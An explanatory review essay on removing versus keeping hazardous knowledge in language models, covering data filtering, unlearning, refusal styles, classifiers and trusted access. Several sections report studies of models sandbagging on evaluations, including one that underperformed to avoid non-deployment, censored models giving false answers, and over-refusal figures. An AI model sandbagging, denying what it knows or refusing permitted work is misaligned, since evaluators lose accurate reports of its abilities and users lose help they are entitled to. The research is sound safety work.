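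How much this matters depends on how much the user has to supply. In the tiger example, the user supplies only one short definition, made of concepts the model already has. Dangerous biology may depend on many specialised results, and someone who can find and select them all has less need of the model. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if a model can look up harmful information with a search tool, a person can usually look it up too, so the model adds little. Their argument is weaker if the model can also pick out the relevant papers and explain them to a novice.

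Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect such filters to be imperfect, because whether a request is harmful depends on its context. They also consider teaching a model that certain knowledge is off limits, but developers would have to foresee the harmful uses. A refusal could even help an attacker, since refusing to explain one recipe among many suggests that the recipe works.

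### Can an ignorant model review a document?

A model that lacks knowledge of a topic could also use supplied information to check other people's work. Suppose a hotel manager asks a model that knows nothing about household chemicals to check a cleaning schedule. The schedule tells staff to bleach the bathroom floor and then go over it with an ammonia cleaner. If the manager also pastes in the warning from the bleach bottle, the model can compare the two and catch the mistake. Without the warning, nothing in the prompt identifies the second step as dangerous.

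O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test resembles the version with the label, but reviewing a document is often more like the version without the label, because the person asking doesn't know what is missing. A provider could give the model a reference database on the subject, perhaps only for trusted users, but the model would still have to detect when it needs to look something up.

Nobody appears to have tested how well filtered models review documents on the subject removed from their training data, or whether they recognize when a text they are given is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models only for facts, and the models had no chatbot training, so there was little reason to expect them to object to a passage.

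Evidence from related experiments is mixed. Rathi and Radford's probes suggest that a filtered model could recognize that a text is about the subject removed from its training data, but might not reliably distinguish a dangerous protocol from a routine one.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that removing risky text from training data makes a model worse at recognising it. In their method, as in Rathi and Radford's loss masking, the model reads the risky words but isn't trained to produce them. It is still trained to predict the harmless words that follow, which is easier if it understands the risky ones. They report that the method improved models' recognition of toxic text without making their own writing more toxic.

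A model trained this way on hazardous science might therefore review documents better than one that had never seen the subject. But the danger in a protocol may depend on a fact missing from the document, whereas a reader can usually recognise abuse from the words alone.

### Why models refuse when documents are supplied

Adding documents can also change the reason a model gives for refusing. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five ordinary open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 346 harmful questions. The models received each question with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that at least partly answered it, with articles on the same subject that didn't, and with articles on unrelated subjects such as birds. The table gives the percentage of replies that conveyed the harmful information, as judged by another language model.

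| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Same subject, no answer | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Supplying the answer roughly tripled Gemma's rate of harmful replies and raised the other models' rates even more. Part of the models' apparent safety may therefore have come from not knowing the answers. This explanation is supported by where harmful replies increased most, since many of those categories, such as explosives and radiological weapons, require technical information. The concern is greater for a filtered model, which may seem safe on its missing subject only because it lacks the knowledge. A single article in the prompt could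 remove that protection.

Models generally refused for lack of information more often when the documents didn't contain the answer, and even more often when the documents were irrelevant. One question was about a method, described in a particular book, of causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, Phi-4 declined because the request was harmful and suggested contacting the authorities. Given articles on gardening, it also withheld the method, but said only that the documents didn't cover the subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that a refusal for lack of information shouldn't count as true safety, which depends on the model being unwilling to give dangerous advice.

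The instructions probably explain much of this change. Whenever the researchers supplied documents, they told the model to answer using only those documents. A model that follows this instruction will report that an article about birds doesn't contain the answer, even if it also recognises the danger. The instruction also discouraged the models from using their own harmful knowledge, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that a longer prompt doesn't make models unsafe by itself. Still, the Phi-4 example shows that a model can report a gap in its information without giving a warning, and a filtered model could easily do the same.

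The counts of each type of refusal are approximate. Another language model sorted the refusals, and it agreed with each of two human annotators on about 85% of a sample of 100. In most disagreements, the humans thought the reply wasn't a refusal. Some replies gave both reasons, and the only category for these was "other".

One model, Qwen, gave harmful replies clearly more often when it had articles on the same subject that lacked the answer than when it had no documents. It refused one question outright without documents, but with the articles, it noted that they lacked the information and then gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge. A model that had never learned the subject would have had much less knowledge to draw on, which is an advantage of filtering over refusal training.

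### Working out missing facts from hints

A user may not need to supply a missing fact if the model can infer it from the data the filter left in. The model might write out its reasoning, or it might reach the conclusion with no written steps, which *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) calls out-of-context reasoning. For example, a model may immediately name the writer who won the Nobel Prize in the year Taylor Swift was born, presumably by combining two facts internally. In other cases, part of the reasoning may take place during training.

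Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could connect hints scattered across many training documents. They trained GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance and direction between known cities and a place called "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no statement identified the place. After training, the model could name City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, though not reliably. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four kinds of task where they compared the two. When they instead put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt and didn't let the model write out its reasoning, GPT-3.5 did worse than it had after training.

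In this experiment, the city stands for a dangerous fact, and the distances stand for hints that a filter would miss. But the model already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. A model trained without dangerous biology would have to infer something it had never read about. It would also have to find the hints among billions of unrelated words, whereas Treutlein and colleagues trained their model only on statements about the hidden cities, roughly 5,000 for each.

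Later studies found other inferences of this kind, but these also led to something already in the model's training data. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that GPT-4o could combine facts from its training with later observations to infer a chatbot's name. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, researchers trained a model on 90 individually harmless details that matched Hitler's biography, and it adopted a Hitler persona.

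Such inferences can also be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and concluded that the same mechanism produces both correct inferences and hallucinations, because a model can associate two concepts even when neither causes the other.

The closed-book results are more direct evidence about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance even though they had been trained on plenty of ordinary biology, so they can't have reconstructed much of what was missing. But these were modest models that answered without writing out any reasoning. A far more capable model might derive more from the same material by reasoning step by step, and none of these experiments tested that.

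## How can real ignorance be told from hidden knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues chose the training data for their filtered models, so they had good reason to attribute a near-chance score to ignorance. An outside evaluator usually has only the model's answers to go on. If a chatbot says it doesn't know what happens when bleach meets ammonia, it may never have learned, its developer may have trained it to withhold the fact, or it may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The reply could be identical in each case.

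The cause of a low score matters when a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot do a particular kind of harm. That argument works only if the model lacks the knowledge. If the model has the knowledge but withholds it, the developer has to show that nobody can extract it, which is much harder because people often get past refusals. If the model is sandbagging, its low score is not evidence that it is safe.

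A developer can also create the problem by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that shallow unlearning may leave a model that does badly on tests of a dangerous ability but still has it. The "I don't know" tuning described earlier, which hardly changed what the model knew, could have this effect.

### Underperforming on purpose

Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed early on that models could do this selectively, scoring low on tests of hazardous knowledge while keeping up their scores on ordinary tests. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model readily gave the right answers under other instructions, so it evidently knew them.

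The models in that experiment were following instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* also describes an experiment with less direct pressure. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and it mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning.

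In both experiments, the researchers could learn what the model could do by changing its instructions. An evaluator testing for dangerous knowledge may not be able to make that comparison. *Propensities Please* (2026) avoids this problem by using harmless data-analysis questions and telling the model that they stand in for a test of a dangerous ability. It then trains the model on synthetic documents that support this claim and checks whether the model's score falls once it believes the claim. This can show that a model is inclined to sandbag, but not whether it did so on any particular test.

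### Clues in the answers

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. One of their methods is a multiple-choice test. A person who has really forgotten will guess and score near chance. A score well below chance suggests the person recognises the right answers and avoids them.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small models, with 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. When Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately, their lowest score in any subject was 15.6%, still above the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the models mostly gave the same answers as before. The third, a version of Llama, scored worse by choosing the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time, wherever the right answer was.

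Cacioli also asked the models to pick the *least* likely answer. Two of them scored well below chance in most subjects, as low as 2.4%. They could avoid right answers, but they didn't do so when told to underperform. A score far below chance would therefore be good evidence of hidden knowledge. A chance score is only weak evidence of ignorance, though unlearning research usually counts it as success.

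Answers that cluster on certain positions might be a warning sign instead. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a follow-up, cautions against relying on this signal alone. One reason for caution is that some of Gu and colleagues' unlearned models also kept choosing the same position, probably because unlearning had damaged them and not because they were hiding anything.

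Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, look for a different oddity, which is a model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones. They borrow a formula from the design of school examinations:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The researchers estimated these values from the responses of up to 192 models to eight safety tests, so they can calculate how likely any pattern of passes and failures is.

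The researchers then told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, this instruction applied only to one category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. The method caught at least 80% of these selective cases when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. A model that changes its behaviour on every question is harder to catch this way because it may look like a model of different ability, so the researchers compare its score with an earlier one.

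These models were exaggerating their caution, not hiding facts. On a knowledge test, the method might also flag real ignorance, because a model trained without virology would fail easy virology questions and pass hard ones in other subjects. The formula marks that kind of pattern as suspicious.

### The auditing games

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a more demanding test in which one team hid sandbagging models from another. In the main game, a red team prepared five models. Three were benign, and two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a "password", which let the red team prove that they still had the ability. A blue team, which knew none of this, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. It also had a small model that it knew to be honest, for comparison.

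The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before training was allowed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one set of hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
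| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team judged only one of the five models correctly at first, and only two by the end. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit to deploy. The percentages may exaggerate the team's confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for an accusation to count as correct.

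The blue team's most instructive mistake was about Yew. Yew was essentially the same small model that the team had as its honest reference, so its errors were real. But the team expected the models to be more capable than the reference, and took some of Yew's failures as deliberate. People who don't know what a model should be able to do can evidently mistake inability for concealment as easily as the reverse.

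Probes did better than reading transcripts and correctly pointed to Cedar across many tasks. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the result, partly because they also raised false alarms.

The most useful technique was to train a model on a single correct example of the task. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the researchers tested it on Oak only after the game. But it also improved some benign models. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, and at noughts and crosses, a model could win by repeating the moves in the example because its opponent always played the same way.

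Even with a real sandbagger, the size of the gain was misleading. Oak improved by about 35 points on the hacking exercises after training, but the password raised its score by only 13, so much of the improvement must have come from something other than the ability the red team had hidden. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and recommend this kind of training before developers measure a model's abilities.

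The rules of the game required the benign models to score within five points of the models they came from, because the organisers had no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost an ability. A developer who claims that a model has unlearned dangerous biology needs that kind of verification.

The game involved one blue team and a handful of models, too few to give detection rates that would apply elsewhere. In an easier trial game, the same approach caught one of two sandbagging models and made no false accusations. It may also be easier to restore the abilities of a model with a password than those of a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

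### Models that deny facts they know

Researchers built all of those sandbagging models. Chinese developers provide a more natural case because they train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They compared the replies with more than 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model.

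The models often refused, changed the subject or made false claims, but when asked the same question several times, they occasionally answered truthfully. Qwen3, for example, usually gave false answers about the Uyghurs but sometimes stated the facts it normally contradicted. A model can't do that reliably unless it has learned the facts.

Further training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects raised the share of facts the smaller model produced over ten attempts at each question from 26% to 73%. The examples contained none of the censored facts, so the model must already have known the ones it produced. The researchers had picked questions that drew especially inaccurate answers, so these percentages don't describe political questions in general.

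Counting refusals would miss most of this censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) tested the model DeepSeek-V3 on 10,030 prompts that a related model tended to censor. DeepSeek-V3 refused only 48 outright, but answered 1,296 with stock praise of China that didn't address the question. Someone who didn't know the history might think the model was ignorant, or believe its answer.

Casademunt and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of identical statements, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to give false information. These probes detected false political answers fairly well. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from probes trained on about 153,000 conversations. On clearly true and clearly false political answers, the probes had an AUC of at least 98% for every model except the smallest. AUC is the chance that a probe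 rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one.

The researchers also tested the probe on denials that nobody could judge from the words alone. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but the researchers had trained only one of them to pursue it, so only that model's denials were false. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. In principle, the same approach could separate an honest "I don't know" from a false one, though the researchers didn't try it on unlearned models.

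The lie-detecting probe might not work on models tuned to say "I don't know". It did little better than chance, with an AUC of 63%, on a model trained to sandbag at mathematics and deny doing so. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed that it had such a goal. When they included an example of its sandbagging in the conversation, the AUC rose to 93%. The probe can detect only what the model represents as false. If "I don't know" tuning has taught a model only a phrase, the probe may find no lie even though the knowledge is still there.

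### When a recovered score misleads

Another way to look for hidden knowledge is to train the model on something unrelated and see whether the missing knowledge returns. In a short project posted on an online forum, a researcher did this with six copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each treated with a different method for unlearning dangerous biology. The researcher tested them on the biology part of WMDP and the general test MMLU before and after training them on school mathematics problems. The original Llama scored 73.2% on WMDP, and guessing scores 25% on both tests.

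| Unlearning method | WMDP before and after | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1%, 69.5% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| A variant of RMU | 34.0%, 57.8% | 65.3%, 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8%, 49.3% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| A variant of NPO | 27.2%, 44.3% | 54.7%, 57.1% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 26.4%, 54.1% | 24.9%, 54.7% |
| A form of "I don't know" tuning | 35.2%, 40.4% | 47.3%, 41.1% |

School mathematics contains no virology, so the training is very unlikely to have taught the models the answers. RMU's low score was therefore a poor measure of the knowledge left in its weights. The gradient-ascent model's low score was also misleading, because the model was broken rather than selectively ignorant. Its MMLU score was at chance too, and the training repaired its general abilities.

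The higher scores were also misleading. In a related experiment, the researcher raised the scores of the two RMU models by altering their activations, then read their explanations for a sample of questions where their answers had changed. Only 40% of the explanations from one model and 47% from the other supported the correct answer. The rest contradicted the chosen answer, gave it no support or made no sense. A smaller check of the models trained on mathematics found a similar pattern. The two NPO models still wrote incoherent text, although their test scores had risen.

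The other half of the recovered answers were not necessarily lucky guesses. Even on questions that the RMU models got right both before and after the change, only 60% to 63% of the explanations held up. Contradictory or incoherent reasoning appeared in 30% to 37% of those answers, compared with about 7% for the original Llama. Unlearning had apparently damaged the models' ability to explain what they knew. The samples were small, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that the models often chose the right letter without giving a sensible reason for it.

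A comparison with a model that never learned the subject would make such results easier to interpret. If both models get the same further training, then roughly

hidden knowledge ≈ gain of the suspect model − gain of the never-taught model

*SHRED* made this comparison for its invented authors, and the difference was large. The comparison would also have helped the blue team, because it subtracts whatever the training teaches. But a developer would have to pretrain a second model without the subject, and might then prefer to release that filtered model instead. Written explanations would still need checking, because the formula can't be more accurate than the test that measures the gains.

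### Is a model that conceals its knowledge a better judge?

A model that conceals a subject might still reason about it well enough to review other people's work. An experiment by Casademunt and colleagues gives some support for this. They showed the censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The censored models did almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini, and could recognise falsehoods they had produced themselves.

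The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they asked directly whether the last answer had contained anything inaccurate or biased, the larger model still did fairly well, though it reported problems too often. The smaller model reported problems more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The smaller model had enough knowledge to judge the answers, but that question didn't bring it out.

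Evidence from DeepSeek's models is also mixed. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 11.1% of valid answers contained none of the relevant keywords, although those words appeared in the model's written reasoning. The model seems to have reasoned about the subject in those cases and then left it out of the answer. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-70B, by contrast, often ended its written reasoning as soon as it began and then refused to answer. Training a model to conceal a subject can therefore affect whether it reasons about that subject at all, at least in writing.

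A concealing model has an advantage over an ignorant one because it has the facts needed to spot a mistake. But an ignorant model's errors have no motive or trained bias behind them. A censored model's errors favour the official account, and a sandbagging model could approve a dangerous plan it knew enough to reject.

Unlearned models may combine the disadvantages of filtered and concealing models. The RMU models kept enough knowledge to undermine an argument that they are safe because they lack the ability to do harm, but they often couldn't give a coherent reason for a correct answer. No published study appears to have compared filtered, unlearned and concealing models as judges of the same texts. Such a study would need to vary how the question is put, because Casademunt and colleagues' smaller model looked like a competent judge or a hopeless one depending on how the answer was attributed.

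## Should a model understand the dangers it must not help with?

Developers have to decide now, before researchers have compared filtered, unlearned and concealing models, whether to take dangerous knowledge out of a model or leave it in and control how the model uses it. They can also do part of the safety work outside the model, with separate safety software or a system open only to approved users.

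### The case for removing the knowledge

The risk from a dangerous request is roughly

risk ≈ P(refusal fails) × harm the model's answer could do

Refusal training lowers the first factor. Removing the knowledge lowers the second, so an attacker who gets past the refusals gains less.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can also keep the first factor low by watching for new jailbreaks and closing accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, blocked scientists who were using them in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (September 2026).

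No company can do this for a model that people have downloaded. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, so for a determined attacker the first factor is close to 1, and nearly all the protection must come from the second. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar argument about models trained on proteins. It describes strict filtering as one of the most promising safeguards for public models because filtering is often much harder to undo than post-training. It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

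Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, now worries about that use of the research. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote online that the paper was too optimistic because it showed what filtering could do when it should have stressed how attackers get round it, by retraining a public model or putting the missing material in the prompt. O'Brien also no longer accepts the paper's suggestion that a model with a search tool adds little because a person could search too. That may have been true of the chatbots of 2025, but O'Brien, who can already write code, still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock.

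None of this changes the paper's measurements. O'Brien still thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time, but wants developers of public models to invest in methods that stop a model from learning the dangerous material later or reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt. Such methods would also stop a model from checking a document against a safety warning supplied with it.

### What developers say they have removed

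The most detailed account from a leading company is Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Researchers at Anthropic trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on text without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the researchers describe this as a reduction of a third:

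(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filtered model kept two-thirds of an already small lead over guessing. Its scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly.

Chen and colleagues also had trouble getting a filter to recognise harm. Their most accurate classifier on synthetic documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a definition of harmful content. But when they added it to the filter as a second step, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that real web pages differ from the synthetic documents, and that harm is too subtle to specify in a prompt. A much smaller classifier trained on labelled examples worked better.

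AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot applied filtering to a far larger model that it planned to make public, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion weights. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, though it still outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability, which is a much more modest goal than releasing a model that can't hack.

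Other public models have had no filtering of this kind. The company Reflection removed sexual content and personal data from the training text of its model Beam, but *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves filters for individual harms to future models. Beam scored 48.5% on a difficult molecular biology test on which the median expert scored below 33%.

These developers disclose little about how filtering affects refusals or warnings. Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and measures of text prediction, so their models never had to respond to a worried user. AsiaOne mentions only the hacking scores. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones, but these figures reflect all of Beam's safety training and score a flat refusal the same as a helpful redirection.

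### The case for keeping it

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that removing dual-use knowledge can leave blind spots in a model's own safety mechanisms. A model that has lost its detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to identify and avoid similar flaws elsewhere. This could do damage without any attacker, for example if a coding assistant doesn't recognise a common vulnerability and writes it into a customer's program.

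Barez and colleagues argue that good safeguards may require some of the knowledge that developers want to remove. They don't present this as an experimental result, and the work they cite is apparently Longpre and colleagues' study, in which the missing material was toxic text. The marker-based experiment in biology gives more direct evidence, since models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively.

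Like Shumailov and colleagues, Barez and colleagues warn that a model could rebuild a dangerous ability from the harmless knowledge it keeps, such as ordinary programming. They therefore consider unlearning most promising for personal data, where the target is specific and identifiable.

These two objections partly conflict. If a model can easily reconstruct the knowledge it has lost, it should also be able to reconstruct enough to notice a danger. If it can't easily reconstruct it, removal offers more security than Barez and colleagues suggest. Both objections could still hold if a model reconstructs the knowledge only when someone leads it step by step, which an attacker will do but someone who doesn't suspect a danger won't.

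Defensive work is another reason to keep the knowledge. Moonshot argues that public models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected older systems. This inspection involves finding vulnerabilities, which is also the first half of the test on which filtering lowered the score of Moonshot's model. The single published score doesn't show how much of the loss affects defenders.

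A result from Beam fits the view that understanding dangers helps. Reflection trained a separate model on safety and transferred its behaviour to Beam. In early versions, increasing the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion weights, with the same training data, cut over-refusal by 48.7%, but the share of harmful requests it handled correctly fell by 3.1%. A larger model usually knows more, but it is also better at most things, so the improvement may have nothing to do with knowledge of hazards.

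### From flat refusals to partial help

The case for keeping the knowledge has become stronger as developers have started to expect more than a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. One of them, o3, gave full technical details when a question about setting off fireworks from a distance sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same question sounded more like a request for instructions.

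Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a short reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply then earns a reward

r = h × s

where h measures helpfulness and s measures safety, both from 0 to 1. A clearly dangerous reply earns nothing, however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but earns little, because h is low. A reply can also earn a high h indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering a useful alternative. To take invented numbers, a bare refusal to say how much ammonia to add to bleach might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A reply that explains the danger and suggests a safe way to remove the stain might earn 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The training therefore favours genuine refusals over blind ones.

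OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The new test is whether a reply would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving step-by-step guidance or helping with troubleshooting. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not targeted advice. It should still refuse to give even general information to someone who says they want to do harm.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in its safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. On 620 prompts related to biological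 risk, it was as safe as the refusal-trained model and about half a point more helpful. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, found its reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

When the new models failed, they tended to reveal less. Among GPT-5's unsafe replies to the biology prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the safety training may explain only part of the gap.

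The scores provide little information about warnings in particular. On the four-point scale, a flat refusal scores 1 and a reply that offers only safety education or an explanation of the risk scores 2, whether or not it describes the real danger.

A model needs more understanding to help partially than to refuse, which takes only one judgment about the request. To help partially, it has to work out which facts a person needs for safety, which details would help an attacker, and which alternatives are safe. A model that knows no household chemistry might give what looks like a good safe completion, declining to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia and suggesting vinegar in place of the ammonia, even though bleach and vinegar also release a toxic gas when mixed.

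Ignorance could also make one part of the task easier, because a model that never learned the operational details can't include them by mistake. If filtering left its general knowledge intact, it may have only general guidance to offer. But it may also fill the gaps with inventions, as some of Gu and colleagues' unlearned models did. Nobody appears to have published a test of safe-completion training on a filtered or unlearned model.

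Other researchers have also tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse and steers the rest of the reply towards explanations and constructive alternatives. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) focus on the person asking. For subjects such as self-harm, drugs and weapons, they instructed a model to decline kindly, suggest a calming or practical step, name relevant services and end with encouragement. This raised the average quality of its refusals from 72 to 92 out of 100.

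Much of that advice requires no technical knowledge of the hazard, so a filtered model could probably give it. But when Barmina and colleagues trained the model to give it, using 14 handwritten responses matched to thousands of prompts, its replies became less relevant to what people had asked, and the behaviour generalised poorly to other subjects. A model can learn to direct people to help and still not learn to tell them what is wrong.

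### Putting the knowledge outside the model

A developer can also use a separate classifier that checks prompts and replies and blocks the dangerous ones. The classifier has to recognise the danger, so the system still contains some knowledge of it. But the classifier outputs only a verdict, so an attacker who fools it can't make it write out a procedure. The developer can also update it without retraining the chatbot. The disadvantage is that a blocked reply is a blind refusal unless the developer adds an explanation.

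A classifier also protects people only where it is running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) described an 11-month period when Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

Classifiers can also hide weaknesses in the model behind them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026) tested versions of an OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on. With all the production safeguards, the model refused every request for help with evading biosecurity screening. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The assessment took less than three weeks, so the update probably changed the model's behaviour rather than its understanding of biology.

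Another approach is to give approved users more than the public gets. OpenAI does this with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. In May 2026, it extended access to vetted developers and US government partners, on the grounds that advanced AI should favour the people who defend against biological threats (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use the model since September (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026), and in October OpenAI offered sponsored access to eligible university laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). Approval doesn't replace safeguards on the model's behaviour, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists separately from trust-based access.

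This arrangement controls who may use a specialised model, but doesn't by itself remove anything from the public one. Rathi and Radford propose a filtered public model and an unfiltered one for trusted users, which would do both. A researcher who worked on *Deep Ignorance* has suggested a cheaper version. The developer would pretrain a single model on filtered text and then make two copies. One would go to the public after ordinary post-training. The other would first learn the withheld material and go only to registered users, such as biologists. The researcher guesses that the public copy could be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate and would serve more than 99% of users.

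Trusted access works well for people who know they need specialised help, but it doesn't help a cleaner who doesn't know that two products are dangerous together and so will never apply for approval. The public model still has to contain enough knowledge of everyday hazards to warn people about them.

### Weights, topics and jobs

The best policy also depends on what the model is for. The entries in this table are judgements based on the evidence and arguments so far, not test results.

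| The model's job | If the weights are private | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about other subjects | Removal costs little, but refusals and classifiers may be enough | Remove the knowledge |
| Warn ordinary users | Keep the knowledge, train for safe partial help and add a classifier | Remove dangerous procedures but keep the facts that warnings need |
| Judge other people's text or plans | Keep the knowledge and limit who can use the model or what it can output | Avoid this job for severe hazards, and run a private model instead |

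The hardest case is a public model that has to judge severe hazards. It needs detailed knowledge to find a missing precaution in a laboratory protocol, and anyone who downloads it can try to extract that knowledge. Restricting its output to "safe" or "unsafe" would help only until someone retrained it.

The breadth of the removed topic also matters. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) considers removing all high-school chemistry to stop a model from producing dangerous chemical information, and concludes that this would probably be too broad. Maiwald and colleagues removed a much narrower topic, viral proteins, from the training data of protein models and largely preserved performance on other proteins. The damage was concentrated in proteins from viruses that infect humans. This is impressively precise, but protein models, unlike language models, don't have to explain dangers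 to people.

Removing even a narrow topic can make a chatbot less safe. A chatbot can't warn users against mixing bleach and ammonia unless it knows that the mixture gives off toxic gas, and removing that fact would barely hinder an attacker because the bottles already carry the warning. But few people need a procedure for making a virus more dangerous, and a single misuse could be catastrophic. Removal makes the most sense for that kind of knowledge, especially in a public model, even if it leaves the model less able to judge a specialist's work.
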